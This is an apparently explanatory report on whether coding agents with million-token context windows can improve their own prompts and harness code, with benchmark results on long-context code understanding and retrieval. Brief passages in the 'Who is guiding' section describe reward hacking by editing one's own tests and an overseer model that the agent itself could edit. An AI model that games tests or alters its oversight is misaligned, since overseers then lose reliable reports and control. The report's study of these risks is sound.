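# Can Language Models with Very Long Context Windows Improve Their Own Prompts and Code Without Human Guidance?

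## What it means for a model to edit its own prompts and code

A language model is a program that continues a given text. Developers enable it to write software by connecting it to a second, ordinary program that lets it open and change files and run commands. That second program is itself a set of files, so the model can also edit the instructions it works under and the code that calls it. Researchers have built systems that do this repeatedly, with each version writing the next. The amount of text a model can take in at once has also grown, and the leading models of late 2026 accept about a million tokens, enough for a medium-sized code base. The question is whether a model that can read all of its own software at once can also improve it without human guidance.

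### Tokens, windows, agents and harnesses

A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Source code averages very roughly ten tokens per line, but the figure varies with the style of the code and with the model, because each developer splits text differently. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) reports two counts for the same set of bug-fixing jobs. Whole files averaged about 25,400 tokens by a tokenizer from OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, and 32,600 by the count of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, although the larger figure also includes the instructions around the code. Any conversion from lines to tokens is therefore accurate to within about a third at best.

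The *context window* is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. Everything the model uses about the current task has to fit there, including the instructions, the code opened so far, the output of commands, and the model's own earlier reasoning. Its general knowledge of programming is stored in its *weights*, the numbers set by training. In nearly all the research on self-editing, the weights stay fixed, so any gain has to come from the text and code around the model. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) state explicitly in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that their system's weights stay fixed.

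A *coding agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and executing commands. The *harness*, which some papers call the "scaffold", is everything around the model that makes it an agent (prompts, tools, memory, control code). *Self-editing* means that an agent changes its own prompts or harness code.

A model and its harness are separate. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra runs in Codex, the company's own coding harness, but OpenAI reported at the launch that the software company Cognition had also put the model into the harness of its agent Devin. How much a harness contributes depends on the model inside it. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled to play the game Pokémon FireRed even with a harness that gave them many extra tools to help, whereas Claude Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone with a minimal harness. An edit that adds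 a navigation aid could therefore help one model but be useless to its successor.

### One edit, from task to decision

Robeyns and colleagues built an agent that started with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, so it had to rewrite every line to change one. In an early round of self-editing, the agent wrote itself tools for editing part of a file.

In this design, the harness begins the context window with a description of the agent, its tools and the sub-agents it can call. It then adds the task, the contents of any open files and a directory listing, followed by a running record of the model's reasoning, tool calls and their results. When the agent works on itself, its task is to look through an archive of its earlier versions and their scores, identify an improvement and implement it.

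The agent then reads the code. It starts with only file names and calls a tool to copy a file's contents into the context window. Sam-Bodden distinguishes *finding* the place that needs work from *acting* on it, which means knowing enough to edit correctly. A very large window can spare the agent some of the finding, since the harness can load everything without selecting files, but it is less clear that it helps with the acting.

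The model outputs its change as text, which the harness must then apply to the file, and this step can fail. In Sam-Bodden's development tests, patches that the model wrote in a standard format for code changes failed to apply in 7 of 9 attempts. He instead had the model quote the passage to be replaced and write its replacement, and a conventional program built the patch.

The agent then tests the changed code by running it, and any error messages go back into the context window, where the model can respond to them. Passing tests may be enough for an ordinary bug fix. But an edit to the harness is meant to make the agent better at other tasks, so the new version also has to start up and work through a set of those tasks.

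After each edit, a score or check called the *selection signal* determines whether the edit stays. Robeyns and colleagues use a formula that gives half its weight to success on the tasks and a quarter each to cost and running time. The system stores every version in the archive, but the best-scoring one so far makes the next edit, so later versions don't build on a bad edit.

All these steps add text to the context window, and it fills up. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the earlier context with a shorter summary and the agent continues from there, but details get lost. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens ist jetzt für Opus 4.6*, the German edition of a product announcement, complains that searching logs and source code alone can use more than 100,000 tokens, after which compaction starts and the debugging goes in circles. Robeyns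 and colleagues instead give parts of the job to sub-agents, each with its own context, and only the results they return enter the main window. Codex with Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows, according to iGeeksBlog's *GPT-6 Astra brings faster computer use and searchable context*. The information available to an agent after several hours of work therefore depends on the harness as well as the size of the window.

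### How much code fits

Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the three highest-scoring developers on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general capability index were Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2 (65 points), OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra (62) and Google with Gemini 4 Carbon (60). Their models' context windows are all about the same size. Anthropic's *Models overview* and OpenAI's *Models* list a million tokens or slightly more for every current model, including the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that only 922,000 of that model's 1,050,000 tokens can be input, because the window must also hold the answer. The figures for the two newest models come from secondary pages, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* and Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities*, so they deserve a little more caution.

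| Model | Context window (tokens) | Lines of code, at ten tokens a line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 (922,000 as input) | 105,000 (92,200 as input) | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | 1,050,000 | 105,000 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 (922,000 as input) | 105,000 (92,200 as input) | TrustList |
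| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Newsbricks |

Very long context windows are recent. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a window of 200,000 tokens. Its successor, described in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6*, came out on 5 February 2026 with a window of a million. In September 2026, Anthropic's comparison table still listed Haiku 4.5, the small model in the range, at 200,000 tokens, but by November its replacement had a million.

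Most agents' harnesses are probably much smaller than a hundred thousand lines, but some projects are much larger. The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, involved about 535,000 lines. At ten tokens a line, that is 5.35 million tokens, enough to fill more than five context windows before the agent adds any logs or reasoning. Anthropic's announcement promised that developers could load an entire code base and stop using lossy summaries, which is possible for smaller code bases but not for one this large.

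The limit on output is even tighter. The models on Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists write at most 128,000 tokens in one answer, or about 12,800 lines. Writing out 535,000 lines would therefore take an agent at least 42 answers. So an agent can read a medium-sized program all at once but has to rewrite it in pieces, and the later pieces have to fit the earlier ones.

Long requests are also expensive. OpenAI charges double for input once a request to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens, or about 27,000 lines, so a request with 900,000 input tokens costs $18. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced the end of any such surcharge for those two models, so the same request to Opus 4.6 costs $4.50. An agent sends its context again at every step, and developers reduce the cost by caching, which stores the processed form of text that has not changed. This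 is one reason the harness described above adds new material at the end of the window and leaves the beginning alone. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached input, but a hundred steps with a nearly full window on GPT-6 Astra still cost about $180 for input alone.

Models began editing their own prompts and code without million-token context windows, so the technique does not depend on them, though they may well help. In experiments by Robeyns and colleagues, the agent used between 220,000 and 300,000 tokens on an average benchmark problem. The self-editing step took longer, about an hour, but sub-agents kept the context small.

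### Prompt, harness, code base

A model can edit three different kinds of object, and evidence about one does not apply to the others without further argument.

A prompt is text in ordinary language, often no more than a page or two. A badly worded sentence in a prompt produces no error message. It slightly changes the model's chance of success, and an experimenter can detect the change only by running many tasks. A prompt this short hardly needs a long context window, but a long window could help the model revise it by holding the full records of many failed attempts.

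Harness code can crash, and in that respect it is easier to check than a prompt. A better harness might also make the agent better at editing harnesses, which is why people take an interest in the subject. Robeyns and colleagues give this as a motive for their work, in cautious wording ("hopefully compounding"). For the same reason, they decline to call an earlier system by Hu and colleagues, Automated Design of Agentic Systems, self-improving. In that system a fixed agent designs and improves a second one, but never gets any better at designing. Editing the harness also carries a risk, because a fault in the file-editing tool hampers every later repair, including the repair of the tool.

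An ordinary code base is software that the agent works on but does not run on, so even an excellent edit to it can leave the agent no more capable than before. Most company use of coding agents, and most of the evidence on large projects, involves code of this kind. The boundary is not always sharp, because coding tools can edit a harness like any other code base. OpenAI says that its engineers used Astra to find and fix a memory fault that had been slowing down Codex sessions. The model helped repair its own harness, but as a tool the engineers were using.

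### When an edit counts as meaningful

Agents can make any number of edits, and many of these raise some score. We call an edit *meaningful* if it still improves results on held-out tasks at equal cost and does not make later changes harder.

*Held-out tasks* are tasks that played no part in producing or choosing the edit. One reason to insist on them is that an edit can fit the test set too closely. The agent built by Robeyns and colleagues wrote itself a tool for locating definitions in code, and they note that it may have exploited the fact that their benchmarks were mostly in Python. Such a tool might do nothing on a project in another language.

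The other reason is chance. Sam-Bodden ran an identical set-up twice on 70 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, with the model's randomness setting at zero. The first run solved 25 tasks and the second 23, and six tasks, about 9%, changed their outcome. If 9% of outcomes differ between identical runs, the difference between runs has a variance of 0.09 per task, and each run contributes half of it. A single score on 50 tasks then has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.045) = 1.5 tasks. If an agent tries fifteen edits that have no effect and scores each on the same 50 tasks, the best score will on average be about 1.7 standard deviations, or 2.6 tasks, above the true level. The winning edit will seem to have gained about 5 percentage points, and a test on fresh tasks would show that the gain was due to chance. The 9% is a rough figure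 because it comes from a single repetition with a model that had one attempt at each fix and could not run any tests. Agents that take many steps have more chances to diverge, so their scores could well be noisier.

Equal cost matters because a harness can raise its success rate just by spending more on each task. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent has a 30% chance of solving each task in one attempt. With five independent attempts, it would solve 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of tasks at least once. (Papers call this measure *pass@k*, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts.) If tests can pick out the right attempt, an edit that merely tells the agent to try five times will look like a large improvement. A fair comparison gives the old version five attempts too. By the same standard, an edit that lowers the cost without changing the success rate is a real improvement.

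The condition about later changes is the hardest to check. Suppose an agent needs a slightly different version of a function and copies the function instead of generalising it. All tests pass, but whoever fixes a fault in that function next month has two places to change and may know of only one. A score taken right after the edit doesn't reflect this damage, which shows up only over a long series of further edits to the same code. These delayed effects are the biggest difference between a loop that runs for weeks and a single bug fix.

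### Who is guiding

"Without human guidance" covers at least four separate questions, and a system can involve no people on one question while relying heavily on them for another.

Robeyns and colleagues let their agent choose each improvement, but they set the goal themselves by writing the instruction to improve and defining what improvement meant. In the repair of Codex, the goal was narrower, and a team of engineers set it.

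In the same self-editing experiments, people supplied all the tests. The researchers drew 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench, a collection that resembles competitive programming, and built two further sets themselves. In one of these, the agent has to edit a file until it matches the next version in the project's history, so the answer key consists of changes that its developers had already made. The experiments therefore relied on a lot of human judgement, even if nobody intervened while the agent was running. An agent that writes its own tests removes that judgement, but it could then score well because its tests are weak. Raising the score without doing the work it was meant to measure is known as *reward hacking*, and an agent that can edit any file it can open may be able to edit the tests too.

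In this case, a formula decided which versions to keep. No person approved each version, but people had chosen the formula's weights. In a company, a developer who reviews each change before it is merged makes this decision and can reject an edit for reasons that no test covers, such as the copied function above.

Agents sometimes repeat themselves, wander off task or wait for commands that never finish. Robeyns and colleagues used a second language model, called an overseer, to step in when this happens. By default, it runs every 30 seconds, reads a condensed record of the agent's actions, and can send the agent a message or cancel the run. They also cut off each benchmark problem after 300 seconds. The overseer was part of the code the agent could edit.

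## Tests of how well models use very long inputs of code

A model with a million-token context window can accept that much text, but it may still overlook a line in the middle or fail to connect it with a function 300 files away. Results tend to get worse as the input grows, even well below the stated limit, though how much worse depends heavily on the task. Researchers call this decline "context rot", according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*.

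### Why a model can overlook something in its window

Today's language models relate tokens to one another by *attention*. An attention head is one of many small units that do this in parallel. For each token the model processes, the head gives every earlier token a score for relevance, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i and wᵢ is its weight. The head's output is the sum of the tokens' contents, each multiplied by its token's weight.

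Suppose one earlier token holds the answer and scores 10, while all the others score 0. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026, the relevant token gets 22,026 / (22,026 + 1,000), or 96% of the weight, when there are 1,000 others. With a million others, it gets 22,026 / (22,026 + 1,000,000), or about 2%, because its score is the same but there are a thousand times as many irrelevant tokens.

Training on long inputs can make up for this loss of weight by sharpening the scores, because the score advantage needed grows slowly with length. Getting back to 96% among a million tokens requires raising the advantage by the natural logarithm of 1,000, from 10 to about 16.9. A weight of 2% may also be enough. If the other tokens' contents are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and a million of them with a millionth of the weight each leave a remainder of about 0.001. The relevant token's contribution is still about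 20 times larger.

Near-copies are a worse problem because their effects don't cancel out. If a code base has 20 other functions that look almost like the right one and also score 10, the right one gets less than 5% of the weight, even in a short input. Longer inputs usually contain more near-copies.

A real model also has many heads in each of many layers. One head can pick out the right file and a head in a later layer can look for the right line within it, so the example doesn't establish a length at which models must fail. It does suggest testing whether a model can tell similar items apart and whether it can combine several of them.

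### What length costs

In standard attention, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it. An input of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion comparisons per head, and an input of a million tokens needs about 500 billion, which is 100 times as many for 10 times the length. The rest of the model's computation grows in proportion to length, so the total grows by between 10 and 100 times.

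Longer inputs also slow down writing the answer, because the model compares each new token with everything already in the window. Caching saves the model from reprocessing the old text, but it doesn't remove these comparisons, and the cache takes up memory in proportion to the text's length. Some developers have the model compare each token with only a selection of the others (sparse attention) or replace the comparisons with a running summary that takes less computation (linear attention). *OctoLong* (Paul, Helm and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that using either method alone worsens results on long inputs.

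Customers pay part of this cost. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, shared a price list for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in which Google doubled the input price for requests above 200,000 tokens. OpenAI also doubled its input price for long requests. But prices are a poor measure of how much computing long requests need, since Anthropic has dropped its surcharge for them.

### Finding a planted item

In the oldest long-input tests, a model must retrieve one odd sentence hidden in a large amount of unrelated text. Leading models now do this almost perfectly. At a million tokens, GPT-5.5 scores 96% and Gemini 3 Deep Think 99%, according to a table compiled by the website CodingFleet.

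A harder test is MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). Its input is a long, artificial conversation in which a user asks several times for the same kind of text, such as a poem on a given subject. The model has to reproduce one of the answers, such as the third, and the score measures how closely its output matches the original. Most developers now report results on the "8-needle" version, which has eight of these similar answers.

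OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 96.3% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, from February 2026, reports 26.3% at a million tokens, and the company's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, from July, reports 54.0%. The figures for Anthropic's models come from secondary sources. The Decoder reports 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18.5% for the older Sonnet 4.5, while the technology site All Things How reports 78.3% for Opus 4.6.

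| Model | MRCR v2, 8-needle, shorter input | At or near a million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1,000,000) | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1,000,000) | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8% (128,000) | 54.0% | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (128,000) | 26.3% | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% | All Things How |
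| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000) | 78.3% | All Things How |

The table shows fast progress, but its scores can't be used to rank the developers. Google uses its own version of the test and measures at exactly a million tokens, whereas OpenAI's figure covers inputs of about half a million tokens or more and is the best score at any reasoning effort setting. OpenAI left the Claude and Gemini columns blank for this test. When Opus 4.6 came out, the trade site R&D World noted that Anthropic had reported its own score and nobody had independently verified it. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

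Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the score at a million tokens fell from 78.3% to 32.2%, and even at 256,000 tokens it fell by a third. Over the same upgrade, according to All Things How, the share of real software issues solved rose from 80.8% to 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 53.4% to 64.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. A model can evidently get much worse at distinguishing similar items in a very long input and still get better at fixing bugs. Agents on those benchmarks open files as they go, so they may rarely need to search a million tokens at once.

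### Following relations across files

Before an agent edits a program, it has to know what else the edit will affect. A function can depend on a class in a second file, which reads a setting from a third. A model that finds each of the three when asked may still miss how they are connected.

GraphWalks, an OpenAI test, poses this problem in artificial form. The input is a long list of links between the nodes of a network. The model has to name all the nodes a given number of steps from a starting point, or all the nodes that link to a given node (its "parents"). Finding the parents is much like finding which functions in a program call a given function. At a million tokens, CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 at 45.4% on the first task and 58.5% on the second, and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 40% and 72.0%. These numbers are second-hand, and both models are out of date. In the same table, GPT-5.5 scores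 74.0% on MRCR at that length, so following links looks harder than telling similar items apart.

#### LongCodeU

*LONGCODEU* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real code, using 3,983 problems built from 116 Python projects. The projects were all created after June 2024 so that most of the models could not have seen them in training. The inputs ran up to 128,000 tokens, and the tasks ranged from listing every function in the input to naming the functions that a given one calls. Li and colleagues conclude that performance drops sharply past 32,000 tokens and that relations between functions are the hardest part. They tested models from 2024, so the scores below are out of date, but the pattern across tasks is still informative.

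| Task (score in %) | GPT-4o, under 8,000 tokens | GPT-4o, 64,000–128,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under 8,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64,000–128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every function | 85.4 | 31.4 | 88.2 | 15.5 |
| Find the lines that change a variable | 92.0 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 22.7 |
| Find a function from its description | 80.5 | 81.8 | 81.2 | 22.1 |
| Name the functions that a given one calls | 65.4 | 74.6 | 68.1 | 10.0 |
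| Find functions similar to a given one | 72.5 | 34.4 | 66.4 | 5.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got far worse at every task, but the general claim about 32,000 tokens doesn't fit GPT-4o well. Its scores stayed about the same when the answer was in one place, or when the given function included the name of what to look for. They collapsed when it had to go through the whole input, either to list everything or to compare every function with the given one. An agent has to make that same comparison to merge duplicated code.

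#### RepoReasoner

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, asked how much of the difficulty remains when the model has exactly the right files. They hid the expected values in unit tests from 14 Python projects, so the model had to work out what the code would return. In one example, a test from a climate library sets up a surface with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes and checks its shape. The correct answer is (90, 180, 1), and the final 1 can be worked out only from code in other files. To identify the relevant files, they ran each test and recorded every function call.

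DeepSeek-R1, the best of seven models, gave the right value in 69.1% of cases when its input consisted of the files that the test actually used, and in 58.5% when a keyword search chose the files. By these figures, imperfect file selection lowered the score by about 11 points, and failure to work through the right files lowered it by 31. Most errors were wrong values in the correct format. In one case, the model answered with a variable that the program defines only after the line in question.

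A second task gave the model a pool of files and asked which of them the test would run. When GPT-4.1 Mini was given only relevant files, 91% of the files it named were correct, but it named only 36% of those it should have. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to follow chains of dependencies beyond the first link, because a file's import statements list only its direct dependencies. The low figure should be treated with caution, because the scoring may have penalised models for files they never saw. The input stopped at 20,000 tokens, and in the mixed pools it held only a subset of the chain's files.

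Memorizing training data raised the models' scores a little. When the researchers changed the tests' inputs and expected outputs but kept the logic the same, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 69.1% to 65.0% and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 66.6% to 58.8%.

The paper came out in July 2026, but its models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. More importantly, a coding agent could run a test instead of predicting its result. The experiment therefore matters most for effects that no test covers, where the agent can rely only on its reading of the code. It also provides little evidence about the effect of length itself, since no input exceeded 30,000 tokens. It does show that these models had trouble with relations across files long before their context windows were full.

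### Repairing code

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of how well models repair code with inputs of up to a million tokens. It tests models on both answering questions and fixing bugs, at six input lengths starting at 32,000 tokens.

GPT-4 turned suitable GitHub discussions into multiple-choice questions, and the researchers discarded those it could answer without seeing the project. This left 443 questions, from about 4% of the original discussions. The prompt contains the entire project, with the files in alphabetical order, so the model doesn't have to choose which files to read.

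The 600 bugs come from real issues, 100 at each length. Each prompt contains the files the developers changed to fix the bug, plus randomly chosen files from the same project to fill the space. The faulty code is in one or more of about 8 files at 32,000 tokens and about 200 files at a million. The model gets one attempt to write a patch, without running any code, and succeeds if all the project's tests for that issue pass.

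| Model and task (% correct) | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 75.2 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, repairs | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1, questions | 72.6 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4.1, repairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions | 65.5 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 66.6 | – | – |
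| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repairs | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B, questions | 61.9 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 40.0 |

All these models have been superseded, so their absolute scores are not a guide to how current models perform. For most of them, accuracy on the questions barely changes with input length, but the number of successful repairs falls steeply. Small changes in accuracy on the questions could be chance, because at a million tokens there are only 50 questions, each worth two points. Qwen2.5's fall to 40% is too large to be chance. On repairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 24 solved out of 100 at 256,000 tokens to 7 at a million, a drop of more than three standard errors. The necessary files were always in the context window, so missing information can't explain the decline.

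Some of the decline may have causes other than input length. Each length uses different projects, and only seven supply the bugs at a million tokens, so the longest inputs may contain harder bugs. A cleaner experiment would test the same bug at all six lengths by padding the input. It is also easier to score well on the questions, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of them right.

GPT-4.1 was better than any other model tested at answering questions about a million tokens of code, but it fixed almost no bugs at any input length. At 32,000 tokens, it fixed only 1%, while the older GPT-4o fixed 11%, so input length does not explain its poor results. The prompt asks for a patch in the standard format with exact line numbers, and patches of this kind failed to apply in most of Sam-Bodden's attempts. Many of GPT-4.1's patches probably failed for the same reason, though Rando and colleagues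 instead suggest that newer models may be specialising in some tasks at the expense of others.

They also found, unexpectedly, that Gemini 2 Flash did better on questions about projects with longer files at five of the six input lengths. One possible explanation is that a few long files keep related code together, while the same amount of code split into many short files has more connections between files. That would fit the results of the tests on relations. But each half had only 20 to 60 questions, so this result is only suggestive.

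### Whether better training data narrows the gap

If models are poor at following relations because they rarely had to during training, different training data should help. Most long training texts are books, papers and single code projects, and a model can predict most words in a book from the page or two before them.

Paul and colleagues therefore built training texts in which distant parts depend on one another. They started from 92,000 Python files. For each file, a program looked up the definitions of the functions and classes it uses, including those in outside packages, with the kind of tool that lets programmers jump to a definition in an editor. The program put this code before the original file and repeated the process on the new code, for up to ten rounds or until the text reached 128,000 tokens. The deepest dependencies therefore come first in the text, and the original file comes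 last.

To check that these texts require a long memory, the researchers counted "key tokens" in the final 8,000 tokens. A key token is one whose probability, as estimated by two other models, is at least about seven times higher when the model is given the full text rather than only the most recent part. About 7% of tokens in the new texts were key tokens, compared with 1.8% in single code projects and 0.9% in books.

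They then trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (network weights), which are small by current standards, and extended their context windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The new texts made up 12% of the 50 billion tokens used for the extension. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 65.2% on LongCodeBench's questions, 64.8% on a test of finding functions from descriptions, and 29.9% on a set of code tasks that includes tracing which functions call which. A version trained on a more conventional mixture scored about 3 points lower on each. The largest difference, 5 points, was on a test of using tools over a long exchange with a simulated customer.

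The gains are consistent, but the dependency-rich code may not have caused all of them. The comparison model's training mixture also had 30% books instead of 10%, and much less mathematics and academic writing. An experiment that swapped only the 12% that was dependency-rich code would settle this. Paul and colleagues also did not test inputs beyond 128,000 tokens or whether the advantage remains after reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which developers reward a model for successful results. The data seems to narrow the gap somewhat in small models, but the score of 30% on the code tasks leaves most of it open.

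### What the extra room is good for

The surest benefit of a long context window is that a needed file is less likely to be missing. In RepoReasoner, all seven models scored 8 to 15 points lower with files picked by keyword search than with the right files. A harness that loads the whole project includes every dependency within it, and the agent doesn't have to guess from file names which files to open. This approach worked on LongCodeBench, where GPT-4.1 answered 80% of the questions correctly from nearly a million tokens that nobody had sorted by relevance.

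A larger context doesn't always help when the harness fills the extra room with marginally relevant material. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit for searched files from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, the general-purpose Qwen-2.5-14B improved from 36.0% to 40.3%, but its coding counterpart fell from 40.4% to 37.8% and DeepSeek-R1 did not change. An agent that first selects the wrong files can also find the right ones by searching repeatedly, instead of relying on a large window.

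A larger window also leaves more room for history. Compaction happens later, or not at all in a short session, so the agent keeps details that OpenAI says a summary can lose, such as why a fix failed. For an agent that edits itself, this may matter more than room for code, because its own harness is probably small and the rest of the window can hold records of earlier attempts.

Those records consist of many similar runs that differ in a few details, much like the look-alike answers in MRCR. GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that a model can now find the right run among them. Using that run to work out which line of the harness caused the failure is closer to the relation and repair tasks, where scores at a million tokens are lower and come from older models.

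## Comparing whole-repository input with search, retrieval and editing tools

A harness can put an entire code base in the context window, or it can give the agent tools to find the parts it needs. Using tools takes far less compute, but the agent never sees the code it doesn't retrieve, which matters most when a change affects many files.

For example, a developer might want to add a third argument to the Python function `send(message, urgent)` for the customer account that pays for the message. The function is called once in each of 40 files, so the agent has to find all 40 calls and work out which account to pass in each. The program has 300 files of 300 lines each, or about 900,000 tokens at ten tokens a line, so it just fits in a million-token window.

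### Four ways to supply code

The simplest harness joins all the files, each under its path, and adds the task. If the program does not fit in the context window, the harness has to leave some of it out. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, removed comments, tests and files in other programming languages, which raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that fit into two million tokens from 21% to 85%. For tasks that still did not fit, a model ranked the files using their names and the bug report, and the harness added files in that order until the window was full. In the `send` example, the window contains all 40 calls, and the model has to find them by reading.

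To build an embedding index, a program cuts the files into chunks, and a small model turns each chunk into a list of numbers (an embedding). Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness converts the task the same way and returns the closest chunks, perhaps the top 20. A search about accounts that pay for messages would find the billing and messaging code. But it would probably miss a report generator that calls `send` once in 300 lines, because that file resembles neither. And 20 chunks can't cover 40 files anyway.

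An index also has to be updated as the agent edits the code. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) reports that the indexing tool CodeGraph returned a mixture of old and new code in all 30 trials. Codetrip, which switches to a new index only when that index is complete, never returned such a mixture.

A map of symbols lists the functions and classes that each file defines. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) describes the map in Aider, an open-source coding agent. Aider extracts the signatures with a parser, ranks them with a formula similar to Google's PageRank, and keeps the ones that other code refers to most, up to a token limit. Since `send` has 40 callers, the map would probably include it. The map would not include the calls themselves, because they are inside function bodies, so the agent would still have to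 look them up.

Finally, the agent can run the searches itself, using a text-search command such as `grep`. It searches for "send(", reads the matching lines, opens some of the files and searches again for any new names it finds. This needs no preparation and always reads the current code, but a text search can't tell one function called `send` from another. When Xu had Claude Opus 4.8 use `grep` to list all the calls to certain functions in a Python library, about a quarter of the calls it listed were wrong. For a function called `stream` in a web framework, three quarters were wrong.

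A *language server*, the program behind the "find all references" command in many editors, avoids these mistakes by working out which definition each name refers to. When the model used one, its list contained no false calls. But with either tool, the model found only about two thirds of the real calls, or about 27 of the 40. Xu attributes this to the agent stopping too early. The experiment covered only five functions in that library, so the share may differ in other programs.

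### Whether agents find what they need

*ContextBench* (2026) compares the code that agents open with the code that a repair requires, on 1,136 tasks from 66 projects in eight programming languages. For each task, developers started from the known fix and traced the functions, classes and data it depends on. They then gave GPT-5 only this code and checked whether any of several attempts passed the project's tests. A second developer removed unnecessary code. The resulting "gold contexts" average about 460 lines in four files, which would fill less than 0.5% of a million-token window.

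The researchers then recorded what five agents, all using GPT-5, opened on 500 of the tasks. One, mini-SWE-agent, has only a command line, while the other four have special tools for finding code.

| Agent | How it finds code | Needed files opened (%) | Opened files that were needed (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell commands | 68.2 | 70.9 | 47.2 |
| Agentless | Embeddings | 60.9 | 35.2 | 45.2 |
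| SWE-agent | Special search and file commands | 72.6 | 53.7 | 49.0 |
| OpenHands | Special search and file commands | 73.3 | 40.0 | 49.0 |
| Prometheus | Graph of links in the code | 71.7 | 33.6 | 51.2 |

The paper concludes that elaborate harnesses are over-engineered for finding code. The table partly supports this, because the special tools mostly made agents open more files without finding many more of the right ones. Prometheus opened about three files for each one it needed. But it also solved the most tasks, though its four-point lead over mini-SWE-agent on 500 tasks could easily be due to chance.

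An agent may open the right code and still not use it. Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it considered essential, and the lists left out some of the gold context the agents had opened earlier. *ContextBench* reports this "usage drop" as 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for the open model Devstral 2. A model may have used some code without listing it, so these figures could overstate how much went unused. But the two models with the largest drop also solved the fewest tasks.

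Bug reports often name the function at fault, which makes the code easier to find. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests searches for files that may not resemble the request. An error message might point to a test, for example, when the cause is in a file that the message doesn't mention. Qin and Xie recorded agents on 287 such tasks. Codex opened none of the needed files in 27 to 29% of cases, and a simpler agent using an OpenAI model opened none in 35%. Qin and Xie inferred which files were needed largely from what the projects' developers had changed, so an agent might sometimes manage without them. They also didn't measure whether these misses led to failed repairs.

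Another 58 tasks closely resemble the `send` example. Each gives one edited file and the purpose of the edit, and the answer is the other affected files. Qin and Xie tested only ranking methods on these tasks. Across all 345 tasks with an answer, no method was best by every measure. One embedding model ranked the first correct file highest, a larger one found the most correct files in its top 20, and a symbol map fitted the most into 8,000 tokens. A harness that offers several kinds of search therefore seems a better choice than one that relies on a single index.

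### What an edit needs besides the edited code

Sam-Bodden always gave the model the right files, so it didn't have to search for them. On 70 repairs that each involved at least two files, he compared whole files with two shortened versions. One kept the functions that needed changing and reduced the rest to an outline, and the other kept only those functions. The model solved 19 repairs with whole files, 23 with outlines and 25 with only the functions. He had predicted that including the outlines would help, but the model solved slightly more repairs without them.

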